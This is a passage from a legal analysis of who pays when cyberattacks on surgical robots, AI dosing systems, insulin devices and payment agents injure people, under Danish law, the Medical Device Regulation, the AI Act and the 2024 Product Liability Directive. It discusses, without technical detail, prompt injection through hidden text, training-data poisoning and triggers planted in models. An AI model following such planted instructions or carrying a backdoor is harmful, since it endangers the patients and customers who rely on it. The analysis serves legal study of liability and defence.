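Courts can also make negligence easier to prove. When all the evidence lies with the defendant, a judge may presume responsibility unless the defendant shows that it was careful, though this is rare. In U.1957.109H, a 14-year-old girl fell from an amusement park ride when the back of her seat gave way. The Supreme Court held the park liable because the seat was too weak for its purpose and the park couldn't show otherwise. A patient might similarly argue that a robot was too weak to withstand an attack. But the girl had put no unusual strain on the seat, and the manufacturer would reply that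 a cyberattack is a very unusual strain.

Under the courts' own rules on defective products, as Chambers describes them, once the claimant proves a defect, the manufacturer has to prove that it wasn't careless. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, relying on a judgment of the EU Court of Justice, think that patients may use these rules only for products outside the directive, while Chambers presents them as open to claimants alongside the Act. The disagreement matters mostly for old products, because within the ten years a claimant who can prove a defect doesn't need to show carelessness anyway.

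Causation is usually the hardest of the four conditions. In U.2011.354Ø, Somali pirates captured a ship and the crew sued its owner. The captain had not increased the watch in dangerous waters or taught the crew to use the alarms meant for such situations. The court agreed that this was careless but did not hold the owner liable, because the pirates would have captured the ship regardless.

A manufacturer could use the same argument after a cyberattack. Suppose it carelessly left a maintenance password unchanged on all its robots, but the attacker got in by a method that no available defence would have stopped. The carelessness then made no difference to the injury. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja consider this tactic risky because the manufacturer would have to reveal its defences, and the patient's expert could criticise them in detail.

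Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja treat the overwhelming attack as something the manufacturer must prove. But in a negligence claim, the patient normally has to show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. If nobody can reconstruct the attack, nobody can tell whether better security would have stopped it, and the patient loses unless the judge shifts the burden of proof. The piracy case is therefore more dangerous for claimants than they suggest. The same is true under the Act, because the ministry wanted to keep the ordinary rules on causation and adequacy.

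Adequacy should cause less trouble, because an injury to a patient is a fairly predictable result of somebody hijacking a surgical robot. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja expect manufacturers to argue that the user should carry the risk of attacks, and expect judges to reject that argument when only the manufacturer could have prevented the attack.

### Where the attacker's identity matters

The claimant doesn't have to name the attacker in either kind of lawsuit. Under the Act, even the three-year time limit for bringing a claim depends on when the claimant knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the manufacturer.

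Under Article 8(1) of the 1985 directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party helped to cause the damage. The ministry saw no need to copy this into the Danish Act, since Danish law already makes each of several wrongdoers liable to the victim for the whole loss. If a defect and an attacker together injure a patient, the manufacturer has to pay in full and then try to recover a share from the attacker. If the attacker is never found, the manufacturer bears the loss.

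The attacker's identity becomes relevant again under *force majeure*, the principle that very unusual events can excuse someone from liability. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think that attacks by states or terrorists could qualify. They give the example of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and think nobody can reasonably expect a manufacturer to withstand something like it. They would not excuse a manufacturer that fell to a simple and easily preventable attack, even if terrorists carried it out. Still, they expect a judge to see a named terrorist organisation very differently from an ordinary cybercriminal.

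Section 7 does not list force majeure as a defence. The notes to a 2006 amendment, also in Folketingstidende, describe the directive as fully harmonising the law within its scope, which leaves Danish courts little room to add defences. A manufacturer sued under the Act would probably have to argue that the robot wasn't defective, because nobody is entitled to expect a robot to withstand an attack by a state, or that even a well-protected robot would have failed. Force majeure is easier to raise as a defence to a negligence claim.

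When the attacker is unknown, the manufacturer can't prove that it was a state. Pointing to the attack's sophistication wouldn't be enough, because criminals can copy a state's tools and a state can use a stolen password. A court would do better to ask what the attack required and which defences would have stopped it. Experts may be able to answer this from logs and recovered malware without identifying the attacker. A police investigation could supply such evidence, as Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja point out, but police shelve most cybercrime cases.

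If the evidence is gone, the outcome depends largely on which side has the burden of proof. If the court treats the strength of the attack as an excuse, the manufacturer has to prove it. If the court treats it as part of causation, the patient has to show that better security would have helped. Without the missing log file, neither will succeed. No Danish judgment on a cyberattack settles which approach courts should take. The first seems fairer because the manufacturer designed the robot and decided what it would log.

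### Attacks through the hospital's network

A manufacturer might also blame the hospital. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja regard attacks on the connection between surgeon and robot as the hardest for a claimant, because the hospital or its IT contractor controls the network, not the manufacturer. They think the link between the harm and the manufacturer's carelessness is then probably impossible to prove, especially if the hospital broke cybersecurity law, and the patient would have to sue the hospital after losing the case against the manufacturer.

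The Danish scheme bars most patients from that second lawsuit, so blaming the hospital would in practice send them back to the Patient Compensation Association.

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja may also be too lenient on the manufacturer. A manufacturer can't secure every hospital's network, but it can design a robot that checks whether commands come from the surgeon's console and stops safely if messages arrive late or altered. A robot without such checks may be defective even if the attacker came in through the hospital's network. The hospital's carelessness would then not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. As with force majeure, the court needs to know how the attacker got in, but not who the attacker was. If nobody can establish the route, the manufacturer has no good basis for blaming the network.

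### How likely claimants are to win

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja rate both a product liability lawsuit and a negligence lawsuit as likely to succeed. These ratings are legal argument, because no Danish or Nordic court had considered an attack on a surgical robot when they wrote. They relied instead on analogies involving cattle, peat, cigarettes and pirates. Rosager Ludvigsen returns to the subject in a doctoral thesis, *Mutual Influences of Cybersecurity and Law* (2024), and concludes more cautiously that compensation for cyberattacks "should be possible".

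The forecast is reasonable for an attack that used a well-known weakness inside the robot and left usable logs, but it is too optimistic for attacks in general. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja expect claims over network attacks to face serious difficulties, and admit that a patient can only sometimes prove the link to carelessness. Both lawsuits become much harder if the attacker erases the logs, which unidentified attackers have a strong reason to do.

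Danish courts often order the loser to pay the winner's legal costs, but according to Chambers the awards typically don't cover the full amount. A patient with a small injury could win against the manufacturer and still have little left after paying the lawyer.

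## EU safety rules that treat security weaknesses as hazards

Whether a hacked robot is defective depends largely on how well the manufacturer should have protected it. Older Danish judgments offer little guidance on this, but EU safety law answers part of the question by setting out what manufacturers must do before they sell medical devices and certain AI systems. It treats a weakness that lets an attacker in as a hazard to the patient, much like a loose wire. A patient who can show that the manufacturer broke these rules has a stronger claim.

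### Security in the Medical Device Regulation

The hospital patient and the woman with the insulin device would look first to the Medical Device Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2017/745*). It covers software that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as treating or monitoring disease. A dosing system sold to hospitals would be covered, but a general chatbot that doctors use for dosing on their own initiative might not be.

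The definition of a medical device lists software next to instruments and apparatus. The hospital patient could therefore argue that software is also "equipment" under the Danish equipment-failure rule. The region could reply that software would not need to be listed separately if it were already a kind of apparatus.

Under Article 10(2) and Annex I, the manufacturer must run a risk management system throughout the device's life, identifying known and foreseeable hazards, estimating the risk from each, and removing or controlling it. The Regulation defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. This definition doesn't depend on the harm's cause, so a worn gear and a stolen password belong in the same analysis. The risk from a stolen password is harder to estimate, because engineers can measure how fast gears wear but not how likely somebody is to attack.

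Annex I also contains more specific duties:

- **Section 14.2:** remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risks from harmful interaction between software and its IT environment.
- **Section 17.1:** design software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform in line with its intended use.
- **Section 17.2:** develop software according to the state of the art, taking into account risk management, "including information security".
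- **Section 17.4:** set minimum requirements for the hardware, networks and IT security that the software needs, including protection against unauthorised access.
- **Section 18.8:** protect the device, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could keep it from working as intended.

The Regulation explicitly refers to information security and unauthorised access. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja therefore understate how directly it addresses security when they write that EU law considers both the safety and the security of surgical robots without literally mentioning either.

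These duties fit some attacks better than others. Section 18.8 suits a hijacked robot very well. In the insulin case, the attacker changed the training data, not the device, so the woman would do better with section 17.2, since state-of-the-art development presumably includes guarding the training data. In the referral letter case, it's doubtful that anyone gained unauthorised access, because the letter arrived through the normal channel. The patient would instead have to argue that software isn't reliable if a stray sentence can double a dose, or that the manufacturer ignored a harmful interaction with the hospital's other systems.

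Section 17.4 matters in disputes over who is to blame for an attack through the hospital's network. A manufacturer that told the hospital exactly which protections the robot needed can point to the hospital's failure to install them, but one that set no such requirements has broken the Regulation.

### Guidance on cybersecurity

The duties in Annex I are brief, and manufacturers turn to MDCG 2019-16 for the details. This guidance comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national authorities. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* (Jung and Son, 2026) compared ten Korean, American and European documents and found that the EU treats cybersecurity as an extension of safety.

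The guidance defines cybersecurity as protecting devices and information systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption and modification. If somebody modifies a dosing program and this could injure a patient, the weakness that allowed it is a risk under the Regulation, and the manufacturer must reduce it. Not every security weakness creates such a risk. Jung and Son's diagram shows only some security risks overlapping with safety risks.

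MDCG 2019-16 is guidance and doesn't bind anyone. A manufacturer can depart from it without breaking the law if it meets Annex I in some other way, and a court can read Annex I differently. Jung and Son accept that the guidance is formally non-binding but argue that manufacturers need to follow it in practice to get their devices approved. Notified bodies, the organisations that assess most higher-risk devices before sale, consult it when they interpret the Regulation. Jung has prepared such applications in the EU and is in a good position to judge, although the study examined documents and didn't count how often notified bodies refused approval.

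The objection matters less in a lawsuit, because section 17.2 is binding and requires manufacturers to follow the state of the art. A patient's expert could use the guidance as evidence of what competent manufacturers do. But it would be weak evidence about prompt injection, because the current revision dates from 2020, before hospitals used language models.

### Documents and financial cover for injured patients

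Under Article 10(14), a national authority that has reason to believe a device has caused damage must, on request, help the injured patient get the manufacturer's documents demonstrating the device's conformity with the Regulation. The patient's health insurer and other third parties affected by the damage have the same right. A Danish region that has compensated the patient and is considering recourse could argue that it is such a third party.

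This is a duty, not just a power, but it has large gaps. The documents would include the risk analysis and security tests, which might show that the manufacturer never considered a particular attack. They wouldn't necessarily include the logs from the day of the operation. The authority must also respect data protection, and it must protect intellectual property unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

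The authority may refuse disclosure altogether if court proceedings ordinarily deal with it. Danish courts can order disclosure, so the Danish authority would have a plausible reason to send a patient to court. A patient whose only claim is before the Patient Compensation Association has a better argument for getting disclosure from the authority, because no court is involved.

The documents should still exist, because manufacturers must keep them for ten years after selling the last device of that kind, or fifteen years for implants.

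Article 10(16) requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability under the 1985 directive, in proportion to the device's risk class and type and the company's size. It doesn't set an amount or require insurance. This is reasonable when patients are injured one at a time, but a small company whose poisoned update reached ten thousand insulin users could comply and still go bankrupt.

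A manufacturer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it. Under Article 11(5), the representative is liable for defective devices together with the manufacturer if the manufacturer has breached its duties under Article 10. Those duties include designing the device in line with Annex I, so poor security could breach them. The patient can then sue the representative in the EU, though the representative may not have much money.

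### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is more specific than Annex I, which does not mention training data or model weights. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers (the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own names) must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

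The Article addresses ordinary errors and deliberate attacks together. The preamble to the Act's 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), likewise lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks inherent to AI, along with bias and unpredictable behaviour.

The list clearly covers the insulin case but doesn't name prompt injection. A hidden instruction probably counts as an input designed to make the model err, but a provider could object that the model made no error by following the instruction. The general duty to withstand interference with outputs is therefore the safer basis for the hospital patient's claim.

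Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. Read literally, this would transfer the original provider's duties to an unidentified attacker who tampers with the system after supply. A court is unlikely to accept that reading, since Article 15 requires the original provider to guard against such tampering.

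### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the amended text, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. It can also be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

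The insulin device and a commercial dosing system would very probably be high-risk as regulated products. The provider can't avoid this classification by marketing the dosing system as a convenience for doctors, because the amended Article 6 treats any system whose failure would endanger health as a safety component. A dosing system that a hospital builds for its own use may not be high-risk, because the Medical Device Regulation exempts such hospitals from outside assessment, though they must still meet the relevant parts of that regulation's Annex I. The payment agent is probably not high-risk, since making payments isn't among the listed purposes.

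The 2026 amendment kept AI medical devices under the AI Act, though this was uncertain during the negotiations. The European Parliament and Council moved only machinery to the part of the Act where sector rules largely take over, so a medical device with high-risk AI must satisfy both the Act and the Medical Device Regulation.

But this could change. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit duties under the AI Act, including those in Article 15, because sector law already gives equal or better protection. Such a limit would be hard to justify for data poisoning, which the Medical Device Regulation doesn't mention. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) goes further and, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. The version of the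 Medical Device Regulation in force on 9 November 2026 did not include this change.

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly. This exemption covers whole product lines, so a manufacturer that sells its first insulin device of a certain model in July 2028 can go on selling identical ones for years without complying with Article 15. It's unclear whether retraining the AI model would count as a significant change, which is a serious gap for a device that improves through updates.

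Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified. This should cover a dosing system made for Danish public hospitals, since the regions run those hospitals.

The legislators blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Without a cybersecurity standard, experts will have more room to disagree about what Article 15 requires. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment only buys time and leaves in place duties that are too heavy. For an injured patient, the problem is the delay itself, because nobody can breach a duty that doesn't apply yet.

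### The Cyber Resilience Act and its gap for medical devices

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from baby monitors to office software. Most of them apply from December 2027, but the reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also inform affected users. The same duties apply to severe security incidents.

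These reports could help a victim prove that an attack happened and when the manufacturer learned of it. But the Act excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation, so neither the hospital patient nor the woman with the insulin device would benefit. Jung and Son found that reporting under medical device rules depends largely on harm to patients, while companies often handle weaknesses and near misses through separate security processes.

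The Medical Device Regulation also counts a malfunction that might have led to death or serious injury as a serious incident. A weakness that hasn't yet made any device malfunction is much harder to fit into this definition. The maker of a baby monitor may therefore have to report an exploited weakness within a day, while the maker of an insulin device has no equivalent duty under the medical device rules.

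High-risk AI systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also count as meeting the security requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Medical devices can't benefit from this rule because they are excluded from the Cyber Resilience Act. The payment customer might get some help from the Cyber Resilience Act if the company supplied the agent as software, but probably not if it offered the agent only as an online service.

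### Duties without compensation

None of these laws provides compensation for victims. The Medical Device Regulation only confirms that people may claim compensation for defective devices under other EU and national law. Authorities can restrict sales of a device or have it withdrawn, which protects future patients. The fines that the Commission's AI Office collects under the AI Act go into the EU budget.

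The victim has to rely on the breach in her own claim. In a Danish negligence case, the breach supports the argument that the manufacturer was careless, and under the 2024 directive it can lead a court to presume that the product was defective. She still has to connect the breach to her injury. If the manufacturer failed to document its network requirements but the attack came through the training data, that breach won't help her.

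A certificate does not protect the manufacturer from liability either. The notified body assessed the device before the attack, largely from the manufacturer's documents, and may have missed the weakness the attacker found.

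## The 2024 EU Product Liability Directive and attacks by third parties

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 Product Liability Directive, helps a victim most when the product breached EU safety rules, because a court can then presume that the product was defective. Once a defect has led to an injury, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming a hacker. But the victim still has to establish the defect, and a successful attack is not enough to do so.

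The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", so a product first sold on that day would have fallen under neither this directive nor the one it replaces. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

### Software and AI as products

Article 4(1) counts software as a product, which settles a question that the Danish Act of 1989 leaves open. In recital 13, the European Union adds that it makes no difference whether the software sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before a directive's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but nobody can sue on a recital alone.)

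Under Article 4(10)(c), anyone who develops a product for their own use is also a manufacturer. A hospital that builds its own dosing program could therefore be liable as a manufacturer. A public hospital is unlikely to be exempt, because recital 26 includes products made for publicly funded services.

Recital 13 excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or bare source code. The maker of a medical chatbot would have a weak argument that a wrong dose is only information, because the claim concerns the program that worked out the dose. Downloadable model weights are a harder case, since they are a list of numbers that does nothing until a program runs it. A court would probably still treat a working model as software, because it can cause harm when run.

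An online service counts as part of a product if the product can't perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer controls the service. Recital 17 gives the example of a health monitoring service that relies on a product's sensors. If attackers break into the servers behind a device, the victim can therefore bring a claim about the device even if the attackers didn't tamper with the device itself. Internet access is not such a service. But a product that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection may be defective, which would help a patient whose surgical robot kept moving after an attacker cut the connection.

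Article 8 lets the victim claim from several companies. A firm that puts its own brand on somebody else's product counts as the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable as well, and if there is neither, so is the company that stores and ships the product. A victim who can't identify any of these in the EU can ask the shop to name one of them or its own supplier. If the shop doesn't do so within a month, it becomes liable itself.

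### When weak security makes a product defective

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The 1985 directive had only the first half of this definition. Article 7(2) then lists circumstances that courts must take into account, and several of them bear on attacks:

- the foreseeable effect of other products that people use with it, including over a connection (point d)
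- the moment when the product left the manufacturer's control, if that came after the sale (point e)
- safety requirements, "including safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements" (point f)
- recalls and other safety interventions (point g)

Recital 32 confirms that a security weakness can make a product defective, for example when the product breaches safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. Since this is only an example, a product could meet every written requirement and still be defective, which is reasonable when attackers change their methods faster than standards are updated.

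The test depends on what the public at large may expect, not on what the particular patient expected. Under recital 30, safety expectations are especially high for products such as life-sustaining medical devices. Under recital 31, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer can't protect itself by warning in the manual that its AI may follow hidden instructions.

Still, nobody is entitled to expect a product that no attacker could defeat. A steel door isn't defective just because a burglar can cut through it with industrial equipment, but it probably is if he can open it with a plastic card. Recital 55 refers to weaknesses that leave a product less safe than the public may expect, which implies that some weaknesses don't.

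Manufacturers usually repair a weakness after an attack, but under Article 7(3) a court cannot find the earlier version defective just because the manufacturer repaired it. This makes sense, since manufacturers might otherwise hesitate to send out repairs. A court takes a recall into account when assessing defectiveness, but under recital 34 a recall doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective.

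According to Recital 30, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. This suits software particularly well because copies of a program version are normally identical. If one user of an insulin device proves that a version was defective, thousands of others may be able to rely on the result.

### The third-party rule

Article 13(1) prevents courts from reducing or rejecting a manufacturer's liability when both a defect and a third party's act caused the damage. The 1985 directive had a similar rule, but recital 55 of the 2024 directive adds the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability.

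The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but does not have to identify the attacker. Showing that a third party carried out the attack does not help the manufacturer.

Suppose a patient loses 300,000 kroner because an attacker exploited a defect in a surgical robot, and the court considers the attacker 90 percent to blame. Under Article 13(1), the manufacturer must still pay the patient all 300,000, and must find the attacker itself if it wants to recover any of that money. If the court divided the loss according to blame, the manufacturer would pay only 30,000, and the patient would have to recover the other 270,000 from an attacker nobody can find.

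Under Article 13(2), the patient's own carelessness can reduce the compensation. Recital 55 mentions people who negligently fail to install an update that would have prevented the damage. If a court put a fifth of the blame on the owner of a home device for such a failure, an award of 300,000 kroner would fall to 240,000.

Article 13(1) only prevents compensation from being reduced because a third party contributed to the damage. If the product wasn't defective, the victim gets nothing under the directive, even if the attacker's guilt is beyond doubt. The same is true if the product had a defect that played no part in the injury. For example, if a robot has a badly protected maintenance port but the attacker used a stolen password instead, the port didn't cause the injury.

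### Getting evidence from the manufacturer

Once a claimant has brought a case and presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, Article 9 requires the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. After an attack, this could include access logs, test results, earlier reports of the same weakness and the history of an update.

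The manufacturer can't defeat the request just by pointing to trade secrets. The court can protect them by limiting who sees the documents or closing part of the hearing. It can also order the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is millions of lines of log data. Under Recital 42, the evidence to be disclosed also includes documents that the manufacturer has to create by compiling or sorting material it already has.

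The directive's disclosure rules cover only evidence that the defendant has, and recital 43 leaves evidence held by third parties to national law. If the useful logs from an attack are with the hospital's network contractor or a cloud company, the claimant needs the ordinary Danish rules on disclosure. The manufacturer can also ask for the claimant's evidence, such as her phone if she used it to control the device.

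The claimant also needs a plausible case before she can see the defendant's evidence. A patient who knows only that a robot moved strangely can probably meet this requirement. Someone who took a slightly wrong dose for three weeks, and has no sign that anything was wrong with the device, will find it harder.

### The presumptions of defect and causation

Under Article 10(1), the claimant has the burden of proof. The rest of the article contains presumptions that lighten it.

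| Provision | What the claimant has to show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(a) | The defendant failed to disclose evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
| Article 10(2)(b) | The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk of this damage | Defect |
| Article 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances | Defect |
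| Article 10(3) | The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Article 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult, and the defect or the causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The defendant may rebut any of them.

**Failure to disclose.** This presumption applies to a manufacturer that withholds its logs, but probably not to one whose logs the attacker erased, because Article 9 covers only evidence that the manufacturer has. If the product never kept proper logs, the claimant may still be able to rely on recital 46, under which a product that lacks legally required logging functions is presumed defective. The AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems could become important here once it applies.

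**The breached safety requirement** must be mandatory, so a breach of non-binding guidance isn't enough. It must also be intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If a patient is injured, a rule against unauthorised access to a robot's controls would meet this test, but a rule about keeping patient records confidential wouldn't.

It is unclear why the directive needs this presumption, since Article 7(1) already treats a product that lacks the safety required by law as defective, which should leave nothing to rebut. The best explanation may be that many legal duties concern paperwork and testing. A manufacturer that skipped a required security test has broken the law, but it could rebut the presumption by showing that its product would have passed.

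Recital 46 gives a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an example of an obvious malfunction. A surgical robot that suddenly jerks looks similar, but the manufacturer would reply that the robot was following commands and that being hacked is not an ordinary circumstance. The recital gives this reply some support, because it limits foreseeable use to uses that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The patient can answer that the relevant use was the surgeon's, which was lawful, and that the attacker was interfering with it. This argument seems right for a robot. A plausible but wrong line in a dosing draft is harder to call an obvious malfunction, since a doctor read it and did not notice the error.

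If a robot fails to check where its commands come from, an injury from an unexpected movement is typical of that defect, so the court should presume that the defect caused the injury. But under Recital 47, courts judge whether damage is typical mainly by comparing it with similar cases, and there won't be any for new kinds of attack.

The presumption for excessive difficulty will probably be the most useful one for victims of attacked AI systems. Recital 48 lists machine learning and innovative medical devices as signs of complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works or why it makes her case difficult. She does have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The directive doesn't define "likely", but the recital contrasts it with the high degree of probability that national courts often demand. It must therefore mean something less, and courts will have to decide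 how much less.

Article 10(4) could also help claimants answer the argument from the Somali piracy case that the attack would have succeeded anyway. A patient with a poorly protected robot only has to show that the poor protection is a likely cause of the harm. The manufacturer then has to prove that the attack would have succeeded regardless, which is very difficult without logs.

The article refers to excessive difficulties "in particular" because of complexity, so it seems to allow other causes, such as the erased logs in the patient's case, though a manufacturer could dispute this. The presumption can't help someone with no evidence pointing either way. If a robot passes every test the next morning and an ordinary complication explains the injury equally well, a defect isn't likely, and the patient has to rely on the compensation scheme.

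### Updates and missing updates

A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. This was the obvious defence to a cyberattack under the 1985 rules. Article 11(2) now removes it when the defect is due to any of the following and the manufacturer controls it:

- a related service
- software, including updates
- a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety
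- a substantial modification of the product

Article 4(5) defines control broadly. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, either itself or through a third party. Most connected devices and AI systems therefore stay under the manufacturer's control for years after the sale.

This largely solves the problem of poisoned updates. A manufacturer that sends out a corrupted update can't argue that the device was sound when the customer bought it, or that the update was only a maintenance service. The manufacturer supplied the update, and the third-party rule covers an intruder's changes to it.

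Suppose researchers discover a weakness two years after a device went on sale, the manufacturer issues no update, and an attacker exploits the weakness a year later. The manufacturer is liable if an update was necessary to keep the device safe. Under recital 51, the directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, so in effect a manufacturer may choose not to but has to pay for the injuries that follow. A manufacturer has control over a device if it is able to supply updates, even if it doesn't want to. Announcing the end of support after four years may therefore not end its liability, which normally lasts ten years under Article 17.

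The manufacturer is not responsible if it supplied a security update and the owner failed to install it. That is fair when the owner is also the victim, but a hospital patient has no say over when the hospital updates its robots. She would do better to argue that the weakness was in the robot from the start. If she's right, the manufacturer can't use the defence that the defect arose after the sale, so she doesn't need Article 11(2) to remove that defence.

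Direct tampering is the least clear case. If an intruder changes the model in a device without using the update channel, the manufacturer neither made the change nor agreed to it. A claimant could argue that the manufacturer still controlled the device because it was able to supply updates. A literal reading of the definition supports her, but a court may hesitate to adopt it because it would make manufacturers responsible for every change that anyone makes to an updatable product. The claimant would have a safer basis for her claim in the weakness that let the intruder in.

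### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Article 11(1)(e) keeps the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Recital 52 measures this by the most advanced knowledge accessible.

Under the 1985 directive, the development risk defence depended on whether the defect could have been discovered when the product went into circulation. The 2024 directive extends that period for as long as the product is under the manufacturer's control. If a research paper reveals an attack method a year after the sale that nobody could have foreseen at the time, a manufacturer that can still update the product loses the defence.

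The defence also applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect. Security specialists have known about prompt injection for years, so a manufacturer can't call it undiscoverable just because no complete fix exists. A hidden trigger that an attacker trained into a model is a stronger case for the defence, since standard tests can fail to reveal one. But the manufacturer would have to prove that no accessible method could have found the trigger, and the claimant might answer that the defect was the unguarded training data, which anyone could have discovered.

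### Criticism of the defect test for software

Because the weakness behind prompt injection is known, a dispute about it soon becomes a dispute under Article 7 about how much safety people are entitled to expect from a product with a weakness that nobody can fully remove. Legal scholars have long objected that this test is circular, since people are entitled to expect whatever a court thinks they are, and hardly anyone has a view on how well an insulin device should resist data poisoning.

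The usual reply is that the test is deliberately open and that courts fill it in with expert evidence, technical standards and legal requirements. This is a good answer for well-established precautions, such as checking who sent a command, but it is less convincing for AI, where most of the technical standards don't exist yet.

Critics also argue that the test reintroduces negligence. To decide whether a robot was secure enough, a court will ask which precautions were available and what they would have cost, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careful. This criticism has some merit, but the two tests still differ in a lawsuit. The claimant doesn't have to show who at the company knew what, and a manufacturer that did its best and still sold an unsafe robot is liable.

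AI also makes it harder to choose a standard for judging safety. A dosing system might make fewer mistakes than doctors overall and still make one that no doctor would, such as following an instruction hidden in white text. It would then be safer than doctors on average but plainly unsafe in that case. Comparing every system with the best one on the market wouldn't help, because all the others would then be defective, and under Article 7(3) a product is not defective solely because a better one is available.

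Recital 32 supports judging defectiveness by the individual error. It provides that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. Read literally, this would make almost every harmful error by a learning system a defect. But under Article 7(2)(c), the ability to learn is only one of several circumstances, and a recital does not allow a court to ignore the others.

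It would be more workable to ask whether a reasonable design change would have prevented this kind of error without making the system much less useful. Many American courts apply such a test, known as risk-utility, to claims that a product was badly designed. It suits prompt injection quite well, because a developer may be unable to guarantee that a language model never follows a hidden instruction, but can have a simple program block any dose above a fixed limit. Article 7 allows courts to reason this way but does not require it.

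### Losses that count

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a hospital or a company can't use it for its own losses. Article 6 limits claims to death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. A successful claim covers all the resulting financial losses, such as lost income after an injury, and also pain and suffering if national law provides compensation for it.

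The directive excludes damage to property only if the owner uses it exclusively for work, but it excludes the loss of any data used for professional purposes. If an attacked program destroys a laptop that a freelance translator also uses to watch films, the directive covers the laptop but not the translations stored on it. It also covers the translator's family photographs, although under recital 20 their destruction is not automatically a loss if there is a backup.

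In other respects the directive is more generous to claimants than its predecessor. It removes the old 500-euro deductible for property damage, as Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung*. National law can't cap a manufacturer's liability, and under Article 15 the manufacturer can't exclude it in its terms of service.

The directive doesn't help someone who has only lost money. Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, privacy breaches and discrimination, so victims can claim for these only if other rules cover them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. The directive doesn't stop a bank from doing this, because its ban on contractual exclusions applies only to liability under the directive. The EU also withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir,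 2026) notes that the absence of those rules has prompted calls for a new attempt.

An agent that follows a false payment instruction sends money to the wrong person but leaves the data intact and the bank's records accurate. A claimant would therefore have difficulty presenting the stolen money as corrupted data, even though the Swedish parliament's summary of the government's bill describes the new right as covering pure financial loss that results from lost or distorted data.

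### Free software and modified products

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes an insecure program is not liable under the Directive. If a manufacturer builds the program into a commercial product, however, recital 15 makes that manufacturer liable for the program's defects.

It is less clear how this applies to companies that give away AI models. Recital 14 treats software as commercial if the supplier charges for it, or asks for personal data that it uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. A company that releases a model for free to attract customers to its paid services may also be acting commercially. Some "open" models also have licences that restrict their use, so they may not fit the recital's description of software that people can freely use, change and pass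 on.

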